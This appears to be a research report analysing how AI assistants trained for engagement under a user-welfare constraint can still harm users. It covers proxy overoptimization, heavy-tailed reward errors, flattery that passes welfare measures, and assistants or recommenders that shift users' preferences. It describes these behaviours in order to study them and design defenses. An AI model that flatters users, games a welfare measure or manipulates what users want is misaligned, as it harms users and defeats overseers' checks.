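The results would have looked quite different without the group that received advice about hobbies. People who followed the advice they got rated it about one point higher than people who didn't, on a five-point scale of whether it had made them feel better, and their well-being improved more. Both patterns were just as strong for advice about hobbies. About 6–8% of participants moved from below to above the clinical cutoff for depression or anxiety, or got markedly worse. A company without a comparison group might have reported this as harm from personal advice, but the rate was about the same in every group.

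Users' answers can also change with time alone. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, and the outcomes included whether they regretted what they had disclosed. The study tested personalization, but several of the changes it found came mainly from repeated use. A company that surveyed its users before and after an update could easily mistake such changes for effects of the update. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which describes a six-week trial of a well-being app for American students, raises the possibility that the app might help by preventing a decline. Users' scores would then stay flat, and only a comparison group would reveal the benefit.

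### Tracing an outcome to a reply

Even with a good delayed measure of welfare, the company still has to decide which replies to reinforce, which is a credit-assignment problem. After four weeks it has one welfare score for the man with the nightly question. Any of the 28 replies he received may have contributed to that score, and so may anything else that happened to him that month.

The simplest solution is to credit every reply with the full final score and rely on averages over many users. If reassuring replies do harm, they will appear slightly more often in histories that end badly. To see how many users this takes, suppose that many people ask the same nightly question and the assistant decides at random each night whether to reassure them. Final welfare has a standard deviation of 1, each reassuring reply lowers it by 0.01, and the effects add up. For the usual statistical standard,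 an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the number of users is about:

users = 7.85 / (effect² × variance of the assignment)

The variance of one coin flip is 0.25, so the variance of the number of reassuring replies in 28 nights is 28 × 0.25 = 7. In the last row of the table, the company instead gives each person the same style all month, so the effect is 0.28.

| Question | Effect | Variance | Users |
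|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reply on night 12 do harm? | 0.01 | 0.25 | 314,000 |
| Do reassuring replies do harm on average? | 0.01 | 7 | 11,200 |
| Does a month of reassurance do harm? | 0.28 | 0.25 | 400 |

Judging one night's reply takes nearly 800 times as many users as judging a month of replies in one style. Real training is harder, because people ask different questions and the model can write far more than two kinds of reply.

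### Three substitutes for waiting

The three training signals that Anderson and colleagues propose deal with this problem at increasing cost.

The easiest welfare measures to collect are per-turn markers, such as whether a reply encourages a user to consider his girlfriend's point of view. Researchers don't have to wait to see how the user fares, because they rely on psychological theory to link the reply to his later well-being.

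Some evidence supports the marker about other people's perspectives. The sycophantic replies in the Cheng experiments mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and the people who got them were less willing to make up. The MIT trial suggests that markers for warmth can mislead. On average, 47% of the chatbot's text messages were empathetic, compared with 29% in the neutral voice. Text messages also reminded people of the value of human connection more often than either voice did. Yet at equal usage time, the text group ended up lonelier and more dependent. Empathy may not be the cause, since speaking and typing differ in many other ways, but a company that trusted these markers would have ranked text first.

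The second option is a value model, which credits each reply with the change in the forecast:

credit = γ · V(after the reply) − V(before the reply)

V is the predicted outcome and γ is the discount factor, here set to 1. Suppose the forecast for the man rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which adds 0.2 to the total reward, and his survey answer four weeks later is 0.2. If the company applies a final correction of −0.4, the total is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which is how far the outcome fell short of the first forecast. The first forecast doesn't depend on the replies, so this method leaves the best policy unchanged even if the forecasts are poor. But if no survey answer arrives and the company uses the forecasts alone, the total is +0.2. Training then rewards replies that raise the forecast, whether or not those replies help.

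Single credits are also noisy. If the assistant asks the man how he is sleeping and he says he has been awake for three nights, the forecast drops, even though the question only revealed the problem. Good and bad news of this kind cancel out over many users if the forecasts are accurate, but if they aren't, the assistant could learn not to ask. Somebody also still has to choose which outcome the value model predicts, because the model can't define welfare.

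Comparing entire histories is the most expensive option. It avoids dividing the credit among replies, but each comparison contains very little information. If two users get versions that differ by 0.05 standard deviations in welfare, the user with the better version will have the better outcome only 51.4% of the time. Even for the month of reassurance in the example, which lowers welfare by 0.28 standard deviations, the figure is only 58%. Comparing people with similar lives and starting scores would help.

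Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that long-term measurement is too noisy and too invasive to train on. They accept that it is difficult and recommend collecting a small amount of data from people who opt in. They add that companies already optimize for signals such as retention, which can have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody checks. That is a good reason to measure welfare, but it doesn't make the measurements precise enough to train on. Linking months of private conversations to depression scores would also create a very sensitive dataset, and using only volunteers makes the sample less representative.

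### How many users would it take?

Comparing two versions of an assistant is a much easier task than crediting replies. With equal groups, the number of users in each is about:

n = 15.7 × (1 − ρ²) / d²

d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The statistical standard is the same as before. ρ is the correlation between people's first and second scores if the company also surveys them at the start, and zero if it doesn't.

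For welfare, 0.05 standard deviations is a realistic difference to look for, since even large changes to social media rankings usually had smaller effects. A reasonable value for ρ is 0.85. In the MIT trial, initial loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.88, and the margins of error in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial imply a correlation of about 0.84. For engagement, suppose 60% of users return in a given week. A rise to 63% would be a 5% relative increase, the same increase OpenAI aimed for in daily users in late 2025.

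The last column is adjusted for people who ignore surveys, assuming that 2% answer the first survey, as in Google's recommender, and that half of those people answer the second.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Users per group with data | Users per group to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly return | 60% to 63% | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| Weekly return | 60% to 61% | 37,500 | 37,500 |
| Welfare, one survey | 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 315,000 |
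| Welfare, surveys before and after | 0.05 SD | 1,700 | 170,000 |

To detect a change in welfare by surveying users before and after, the company needs fewer than half as many people as it would to detect a three-point change in return visits. But the logs record every return visit within a week at no extra cost, while the company has to ask people about their welfare, wait a month and ask again.

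A company could also pay people to answer. The MIT trial paid $100 to each person who finished, and 39% of recruits did. At those rates, two groups of 1,700 would cost $340,000 and require nearly 9,000 recruits, which is affordable for a company with a billion users. Luettgau and colleagues have already detected a difference of this size with roughly 1,000 people per group. Well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher when GPT-4o had access to personal information about the user than when it didn't.

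Most academic trials are too small for this purpose. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30, which takes only about a thirty-sixth as many people as detecting a difference of 0.05. The MIT trial had about 330 people per mode of conversation, enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.1 standard deviations. The reported differences in loneliness between voice and text were smaller, around 0.04 or 0.05, so they are tentative.

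A small trial is also a poor way to enforce a constraint. With 500 users per group and surveys before and after, a company would miss a true drop of 0.05 standard deviations about two times in three. If its rule were to release any version that wasn't significantly worse, it would have an incentive to run small trials. It should instead require evidence that welfare has fallen by no more than 0.05, which takes about 1,400 people per group if the versions are equally good. It should also compare each new version with a fixed older one. If each monthly release could be 0.05 worse than the last, welfare could fall by 0.6 standard deviations in a year without any release failing the test.

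Welfare can therefore be measured well enough to decide between versions about once a month, but not to score individual replies. The monthly trials can also show whether the markers or forecasts used in training still work.

Larger samples don't correct for who is missing from them. Suppose a new version lowers welfare by 0.5 standard deviations for a tenth of users and leaves the rest unaffected, so the average falls by 0.05. If the harmed users are half as likely to answer the survey, they make up only 5.3% of respondents, and the measured drop is 0.026. If the company can identify the group at risk in advance, such as existing heavy users, it can survey them separately. Because the effect on them is ten times the average effect, 63 per group would be enough even without a first survey. The company also has to keep surveying people who stop using the assistant, since some may have left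 because it made them worse off and others because they no longer needed it.

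## How can the constraint be met while users are harmed?

A company can run monthly trials to compare versions of its assistant, but between trials it has to train on predicted welfare. If the predictions are too high for the replies that raise engagement, the assistant can meet the constraint while its users become worse off. Even with perfect predictions, average welfare across all users can meet the constraint while some users are severely harmed.

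### How training finds the errors

In the three-style example, the floor on average welfare was 0.5, and the best policy was 87.5% warm replies and 12.5% flattering ones. Flattering replies have the highest engagement, 2.0, but a true welfare of −0.2. Suppose the company measures welfare with users' ratings, and users rate flattering replies 0.5. An assistant that always flatters then meets the floor, and engagement rises from 1.475 to 2.0. The constraint no longer reduces engagement, so its multiplier falls to zero. The company records an average welfare of 0.5, but the true average is −0.2.

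The next table shows the effect of smaller errors. Ratings of the other two styles are correct, and measured welfare is 0.5 in every row.

| Users' rating of flattering replies | Best policy under the constraint | Engagement | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (correct) | 12.5% flattering, 87.5% warm | 1.475 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 17% flattering, 83% warm | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 25% flattering, 75% warm | 1.55 | 0.4 |
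| 0.4 | 75% flattering, 25% concise | 1.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 100% flattering | 2.0 | −0.2 |

Increasing the error from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the loss in true welfare from 0.1 to 0.45. Once the rating of flattering replies exceeds 0.3, the best policy combines them with concise replies, whose high welfare score offsets a lot of flattery.

Checking the ratings before training might not reveal the problem. If 2% of the old version's replies were flattering, overrating them by 0.7 would raise average measured welfare by only 0.014. Training then makes every reply flattering, which increases the error in the average to 0.7.

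Even if the measure's errors cancel out at first, training makes them one-sided. Replies that the measure scores too low become rarer, so those errors matter less, while replies it scores too high become more common, especially if they also raise engagement. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery both scores too high and raises engagement.

### Objectives that leave something out

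A measure can also omit part of welfare entirely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that divides limited resources among several things people value, but whose objective includes only some of them. In its example, the designers of a recommender care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so each extra unit of any one of them uses up more of that limit than the last.

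Suppose the feed starts with 3 units each of revenue and quality and 6.4 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.8. Optimizing revenue and quality at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four are at 5. But the optimizer continues past that point and, if no amount can fall below zero, stops with revenue and quality at 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

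Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any objective that omits some of the things people value eventually does unlimited damage, provided that extreme trade-offs between those things stop being worthwhile and the omitted ones can fall far enough. A welfare constraint protects only what its measure covers. If the survey covers only mood and loneliness, the constraint doesn't protect the relationship of the man with the nightly question.

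The theorem describes unlimited optimization, so a company that stopped early enough could end up near 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything the objective omits, which is difficult if nobody has a list of those things. The other is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most. This works if the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond. A company that measures welfare once a month should therefore make only small changes between measurements.

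### How far a learned score can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of replies, then trained a language model to score well on the smaller models.

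The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the true score followed the curve:

R(d) = d · (α − β ln d)

The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α reflects how useful the learned score is at first, and β reflects how quickly the score becomes misleading. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and falls back to zero at about 12.

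Larger reward models and more labels reduced overoptimization, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true score mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Meta's V12 probably failed for a similar reason. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If errors are independent of the true score and vary as much as it does, about half of any measured gain is real, so the true score still rises.

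*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given number of labels can support. In their model, the average gain in true score can't exceed:

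σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true scores among possible replies, K is the limit on KL divergence, and M is the number of labeled comparisons. The fraction p reflects how much can be learned about some prompts from labels on others. A test of the formula treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true scores and used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted.

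With 1,000 comparisons and p at 1, the logarithm is 7.6, so moving the policy further than a KL of 7.6 can't raise the maximum gain and risks overoptimization. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3, which raises the maximum gain by only about a third. If p is 0.01, because most of the labels concern recipes and spreadsheets, 1,000 comparisons support a KL of only 3. The formula is for a score that training maximizes, so it is only a rough guide for a welfare model used in a constraint. But it suggests that a company with a few thousand welfare labels should keep its assistant fairly close to the version people were using when they gave those labels.

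A limit on KL divergence works only if errors in the welfare score aren't too extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed (very large ones are not especially rare), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score with no real improvement while barely diverging from the original model. Suppose one reply in a million gets a welfare score that is 1,000 points too high. If the assistant learns to give that reply once in every 1,000 conversations, average measured welfare rises by a full point, while the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The assistant could then flatter users in the other 999 conversations as much as engagement training encourages and still meet the welfare constraint.

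Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that didn't seem to have such errors. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty can increase true quality without limit, but they doubt errors are independent in practice. For a welfare measure, the simplest precaution is to limit the range of scores, as a survey with answers from one to five does.

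### When a constraint prevents overoptimization

Constraints can also remedy overoptimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used two rewards. One measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The average of several other text metrics served as the true score. When they maximized either reward alone, the true score rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at the true score's peak its proxy point.

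The researchers then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its original version while bringing both rewards to their proxy points and no further. This gave a higher true score than a weighted sum of the rewards, and the result held up better when training lasted three times as long. Lowering the targets by 10% made the model improve less, while raising them by 10% pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Because the rewards were correlated, the best targets for the two together also differed from the best target for each alone.

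A welfare floor has some of the same advantage. Once the assistant meets the floor, training stops pushing measured welfare up, whereas a weighted sum of engagement and welfare would keep pushing it up. A floor that the reference policy already nearly meets therefore requires little optimization against the measure. A much higher floor can push training toward replies that the measure scores inaccurately.

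Moskovitz and colleagues limited every reward, but a company maximizing engagement sets no limit on it. The company keeps searching for more engaging replies, and the constraint blocks only those whose harm the welfare measure detects. In the example, the pressure toward flattery comes entirely from engagement, because the multiplier is zero. The experiment also used two simple rewards and needed some true scores to find the proxy points. A company would need true measurements of welfare to do the same.

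### Harm that averages out

Suppose a million people use an assistant, and the company requires that a new version not lower their average welfare. Under the new version, 990,000 users gain 0.02 standard deviations and 10,000 lose a full standard deviation. The average change is:

(990,000 × 0.02 − 10,000 × 1) / 1,000,000 = +0.0098

The version passes. It would still pass if 19,600 users lost that much.

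*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalent problem for replies "safety compensation". If two replies have costs of −10 and +5, their average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, but the second reply is unsafe. One experiment started with a model whose average cost was within the limit although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did little to change that share, but training with a penalty on each unsafe reply reduced it.

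In terms of welfare, their penalty is:

λ · E[ max( τ − w, 0 ) ]

Under Peng and colleagues' penalty, a reply with high welfare can't offset one below the floor, because only shortfalls count. The fixed penalty that Pandit and colleagues propose also uses a maximum, but applies it to average welfare. If the floor is zero and two replies have welfare of 10 and −5, Pandit and colleagues' penalty is zero, while Peng and colleagues' is 2.5λ.

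Pandit and colleagues avoided a constraint on every reply because they expect training to become brittle when it depends on the worst violation. Such a constraint would also discourage useful conversations that are painful at first, and it wouldn't protect the man who asks his question every night if every reassurance scored slightly above zero.

The new version in the example would fail several other constraints. The table covers the case where 8,000 of the 10,000 harmed users are among the 50,000 heaviest users.

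| Constraint | Example of a requirement | Result for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average change of at least 0 | +0.01, passes |
| Group floor | Average change of at least 0 among the heaviest users | −0.14, fails |
| Chance constraint | At most 0.5% of users lose more than half a standard deviation | 1%, fails |
| Tail-risk limit | Average change of at least −0.2 among the worst-affected 1% | −1, fails |
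| Distributional dominance | No level of welfare that more users fall below than before | Fails at the very bottom |

A chance constraint limits how many people suffer serious harm but not how serious it is. If it allowed 1% of users to lose more than half a standard deviation, those 10,000 people could lose any amount. A tail-risk limit accounts for the size of the loss, but the result depends on where the tail begins. The average change among the worst-affected 5% of users is −0.18, so the version would meet a limit of −0.2 for that group.

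### What these constraints demand in data

The table assumes that the company knows how much each person gained or lost, but nobody can observe the same person using both versions over the same month. A randomized trial can estimate the average change, but in general it can't show how many people were harmed.

The company could instead track how many people fall below a fixed level, such as a cutoff for depression. Suppose 5% of users are below it. If the new version pushes all 10,000 harmed users below the cutoff, the share rises to 6%, and a trial with about 8,200 surveyed users per version would usually detect this. But if welfare follows a bell curve and the harmed users are spread evenly over it, only about 2,100 of them cross the cutoff. Small gains lift about 2,000 other users above it, so the share barely changes.

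Dominance has a similar weakness because it compares distributions rather than individual users. If one user falls from 7 to 3 and another rises from 3 to 7, the distribution doesn't change. Dominance also requires accurate data at every level of welfare. Estimating the shares at all levels at once to within one percentage point takes about 37,000 surveyed users per version. Even that would be too imprecise in the bell-curve case, where only about 130 more people in the million fall three standard deviations below the average.

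A group floor is the most practical of these constraints, because it uses averages, which a trial can measure. Surveying about 770 heavy users per version would be enough to detect a drop of 0.14. But the company has to choose the groups in advance, and susceptible people like those in Williams and colleagues' simulations may not belong to any group it has thought of. Detecting a drop of 0.05 in each of 20 groups would require surveying 126,000 users per version. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless version would fail at least one of the 20 tests 64% of the time.

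Data on the tail is much easier to get during training, because a model can score every reply for harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use these scores to replace Safe RLHF's limit on the average harm score with a comparison of whole distributions. They rank the new model's and the reference model's replies by harm score, compare the two models at each point in the ranking, and add up the improvements. Giving more weight to the replies with the highest harm scores turns this into a constraint on tail risk.

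In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, the version that counted only the replies with the highest harm scores gave safe replies 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Its worst replies were less harmful, but its average harm score was higher, and the reward model tended to give it lower scores for helpfulness. On adversarial prompts from a separate benchmark, GPT-4o-mini rated its replies less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of cases and more harmful in 25%.

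The constraint the researchers trained with counts improvements and ignores deteriorations, so it doesn't guarantee dominance. If costs fell by 1 for the best 90% of replies and rose by 20 for the worst 10%, the total improvement would be 0.9. That would satisfy a requirement of 0.5 even though average cost had risen by 1.1. The researchers report that deteriorations typically shrink toward zero as training converges, but a company would have to check this separately. Tail constraints also depend on the model's scores for unusual conversations, where it has the fewest labels and is most likely to be wrong.

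### How well the defenses work

The most direct defense is to evaluate the assistant with a welfare measure that training never used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends human judgments kept out of training, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. The new measure must not have the same flaws as the one used in training. If the company trained on satisfaction ratings and tested with another satisfaction survey, a flattering assistant would pass both. Asking people weeks later what they did, or whether they regret it, is more likely to distinguish flattery from help.

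Repeated use weakens this defense. If ten harmful candidates each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The held-out test that Chittepu and colleagues proposed in 2025 has the same limitation if a company keeps submitting new candidates until one passes. A 90% confidence level in that test means that the procedure would return a model with an excessive average cost in at most 10% of repetitions with new data, not that 90% of users are safe.

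Fresh labels correct the reward model's mistakes about replies that the old version of the assistant rarely gave. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β · d · ln k to the true score. With the values used earlier and d at 10, the gain would rise from 0.8 with one round to 6.3 with four. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too small. If each round needs a four-week survey, four rounds take about four months. If people keep rating flattery at 0.5, new ratings will repeat the error. Gao and colleagues' experiments couldn't detect this problem because they treated the labels as the truth.

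Limiting how far the policy can move from the starting model reduces the chance that it reaches badly scored replies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes an extreme version of this argument, giving conditions under which almost any objective based on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe, and proving that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes instead. The evidence for today's assistants is less encouraging. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

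A limit on average KL divergence can also miss a large change in replies to a small share of messages. Suppose 2% of messages are about relationships, and the old version flattered users in a tenth of its replies to them. If the new version flatters users in all of these replies and changes nothing else, the divergence is 2.3 for these messages but only 0.046 on average. A limit of 1 on the average would allow this change, but a limit of 1 on each kind of message would not.

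Auditors outside the training process can look for harms that the welfare measure omits. They also need the power to stop a launch, since OpenAI released HH despite its own staff's concerns about flattery. They should start with conversations where training raised engagement sharply while predicted welfare stayed the same, because errors are most likely there, and follow up with the users involved. A random sample would probably be a poor use of their time. The company will want to train on the cases they find. This would correct the known errors, but the cases could no longer serve as an independent test, so the auditors would have to collect new ones for the next version.

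## What if the assistant changes what its user wants?

Asking people weeks later whether they regret following some advice relies on their own judgment, which months of conversations with the assistant can change. Suppose that in March, the man who asks every night about his girlfriend's messages wanted to stop asking. By June he no longer wants to stop, and he honestly tells the company in a survey that the assistant has made his life better. The survey has recorded his opinion correctly, but the assistant has met the welfare constraint by changing what he wants.

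Standard training ignores the possibility that an assistant changes what its user wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that alignment methods usually aim at a fixed set of preferences, and that a personalized assistant also treats its current estimate of what the user wants as a fixed target.

### A judge who can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to users whose standards change. They add a variable θ for the user's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. A reply a can now change both the situation s and the user, with probabilities:

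T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) also depends on θ, so the same person can rate the same reply differently in different states. If one policy is best by the standards of every state the user could reach, the company can train toward it. Otherwise, the company has to decide which states' standards define "best."

Suppose that on each of two nights, the assistant either reassures the man or urges him to talk to his girlfriend. At first, he wants to stop asking for reassurance. If the assistant reassures him on the first night, he wants reassurance by the second. Otherwise, his preferences don't change. In this invented example, he initially rates reassurance −2 and urging +1, but if his preferences change, he rates reassurance +5 and urging −3.

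| Replies | Each night rated by his self that night | Both nights rated by the earlier self | Both nights rated by the later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure, reassure | 3 | −4 | 10 |
| Urge, urge | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Urge, reassure | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Reassure, urge | −5 | −1 | 2 |
| No assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the company requires a total rating of at least 2 from the user. If it surveys him each night, constant reassurance passes with 3. If it asks him about both nights at the end, constant reassurance gets 10. Before his preferences changed, he would have given it −4. If reassurance also brings him back more often, an assistant that maximizes engagement under this constraint will constantly reassure him.

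The earlier self may not always be the right judge, even when the ratings are the same as in the previous example. A reading app can recommend a difficult novel, which a new user rates −2, or a thriller, which she rates +1. After one difficult novel she comes to like them, rates the next one +5 and finds thrillers dull. Most people would side with the later self here. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story in one of their own examples, and conclude that mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right judge.

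They compare eight possible answers. The table applies each to the man's two nights.

| Whose judgment counts | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His self at each moment | Reassures twice | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| His final self | Reassures twice | Ignores every earlier objection |
| His initial self | Urges twice | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
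| The self he would have become without the assistant | Urges twice | Gives no credit for helping him improve on that |
| His self at each moment, with no change to his preferences allowed | Urges twice | Rules out teaching |
| His current self, one reply at a time | Urges twice | Misses delayed effects and can still permit influence |
| One self that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to justify the choice |
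| Every self he could become | Nothing | Often permits nothing at all |

Judging an assistant by what its user initially wanted doesn't even prevent it from influencing him. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. An assistant acting on this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would hate the life once he had it. And if a user already believes in conspiracy theories when the company records his preferences, an assistant that follows those preferences would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Asking him again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because he may keep giving the same answer.

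The last rule in the table requires every possible self to prefer the assistant to no assistant. It would allow help that all of them welcome, but no such help exists in the example because each self objects to what the other wants.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the first rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished replies is closer to the second. A survey about regret is also closer to the second, and because it comes later, the assistant has more time to change the user before they answer.

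### How far ahead training looks

An assistant trained to maximize tonight's rating would urge the man to talk to his girlfriend, because his earlier self prefers that. One trained to maximize both nights' ratings together would reassure him, accepting a low first rating for a much higher second one.

The switch comes later if the later self rates reassurance at only 1.5. Over n nights, constant reassurance then earns −2 + 1.5(n − 1) and constant urging earns n, so the two are equal at seven nights and reassurance earns more from the eighth. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple case in which the user changes permanently from one self to another. If the changed user gives a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon (the period over which training adds up rewards) is long enough.

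Short training horizons seem preferable here, partly because they put some kinds of influence out of reach. A policy can't learn a ten-step plan if training only counts five steps. But a short horizon leaves out later harms as well as later gains. Clickbait earns a click now and makes people trust the recommendations less afterwards, so only training with a longer horizon would discourage it. Training also didn't need a long horizon to produce the harmful advice that Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded.

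Under a welfare constraint, training has to look months ahead to count delayed harm, but over months a policy can also earn more reward by changing the user's standards. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, suggest splitting a recommender so that only the part that represents the user's engagement avoids long-horizon training. Training for an assistant could similarly count engagement one reply at a time and welfare over months. This would remove training's incentive to make people want more conversations, though choosing which version to release by user retention would bring some of it back. If welfare is measured by the user's own later opinion, the incentive to change that opinion also remains.

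### Recommenders that shift their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase engagement over time. To test for it, they imagine training the recommender the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect what people want. If the resulting policy would recommend something different in any situation, the original policy is exploiting its influence.

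Researchers simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and showed each of them 30 recommended articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Seeing articles from the other side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles. With these users, a standard learning algorithm learned to start by inferring the user's politics. It then spent much of the second quarter of the session showing articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked, and showed articles from the user's own side for the rest of the session. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user because it would not have gained clicks.

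The polarizing effect was built into the simulation, so the result can't show how easily real readers polarize. It does show that an algorithm rewarded only for clicks can find such an effect without being told about it. A crude strategy that tried sources at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful one got about as many clicks as the manipulative one, so avoiding manipulation would have lost the company few clicks in this case. Repeated training runs still kept arriving at the manipulative strategy.

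The loss was larger in a simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers compared a short-horizon recommender with two long-horizon ones, one trained for engagement alone and one also trained to choose items that users would like under both their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations. The table shows how much value users would get from the chosen items by each standard.

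| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. The penalty reversed this pattern but reduced engagement by 30%. The short-horizon recommender also shifted people's tastes, but less.

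A company can't read people's preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and to predict how a new recommender would change them. Training against this model worked nearly as well. But the researchers had designed the environment to reward manipulation, and they had built into the model how users turn preferences into choices. Real conversations would be much harder to model.

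### A month with a relationship-seeking assistant

The best evidence in people comes from the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to versions of Llama that were relationship-seeking to different degrees. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experience. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics.

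People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, but most of that lead disappeared. The table shows their effect on other outcomes, compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome | Effect | Change during the month, all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell, and fell faster with relationship-seeking |
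| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose, and rose faster with relationship-seeking |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |

The third row is the most relevant here because the version people happened to get changed what they wanted afterwards. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one such conversation, and the version they talked to had no detectable effect on this intention a month later.

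Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern as "wanting" separating from "liking". Over the month, 23% of participants grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the AI less. Relationship-seeking versions led to about one additional such case for every 23 people exposed to them, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. These figures rest on a few survey questions. The rise in sadness also came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and being sad about that doesn't necessarily mean they depended on the AI.

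The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect, good or bad, on scales of emotional or social health. A welfare floor based on those scales would therefore have allowed a version that made people want more AI companionship without making them better off.

The trial also counts against the simplest version of the worry, that a dependent user will keep giving the assistant higher ratings. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell, while people came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. A constraint based on how much people like the assistant would have become harder for the relationship-seeking versions to meet, even though there was more demand for companionship, which an engagement objective rewards.

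### Shorter and longer studies

Preferences can shift much faster than this. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held regardless of their original preference.

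Shi and colleagues also analyzed the month-long ChatGPT trial that Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI. After personal or open-ended conversations, the share of people who would take a personal matter to a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

Neither result is necessarily evidence of manipulation. People who had wanted a human partner found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so they may have changed their preferences because they learned something. A company that tried to prevent every change in preferences would also prevent changes that come from learning.

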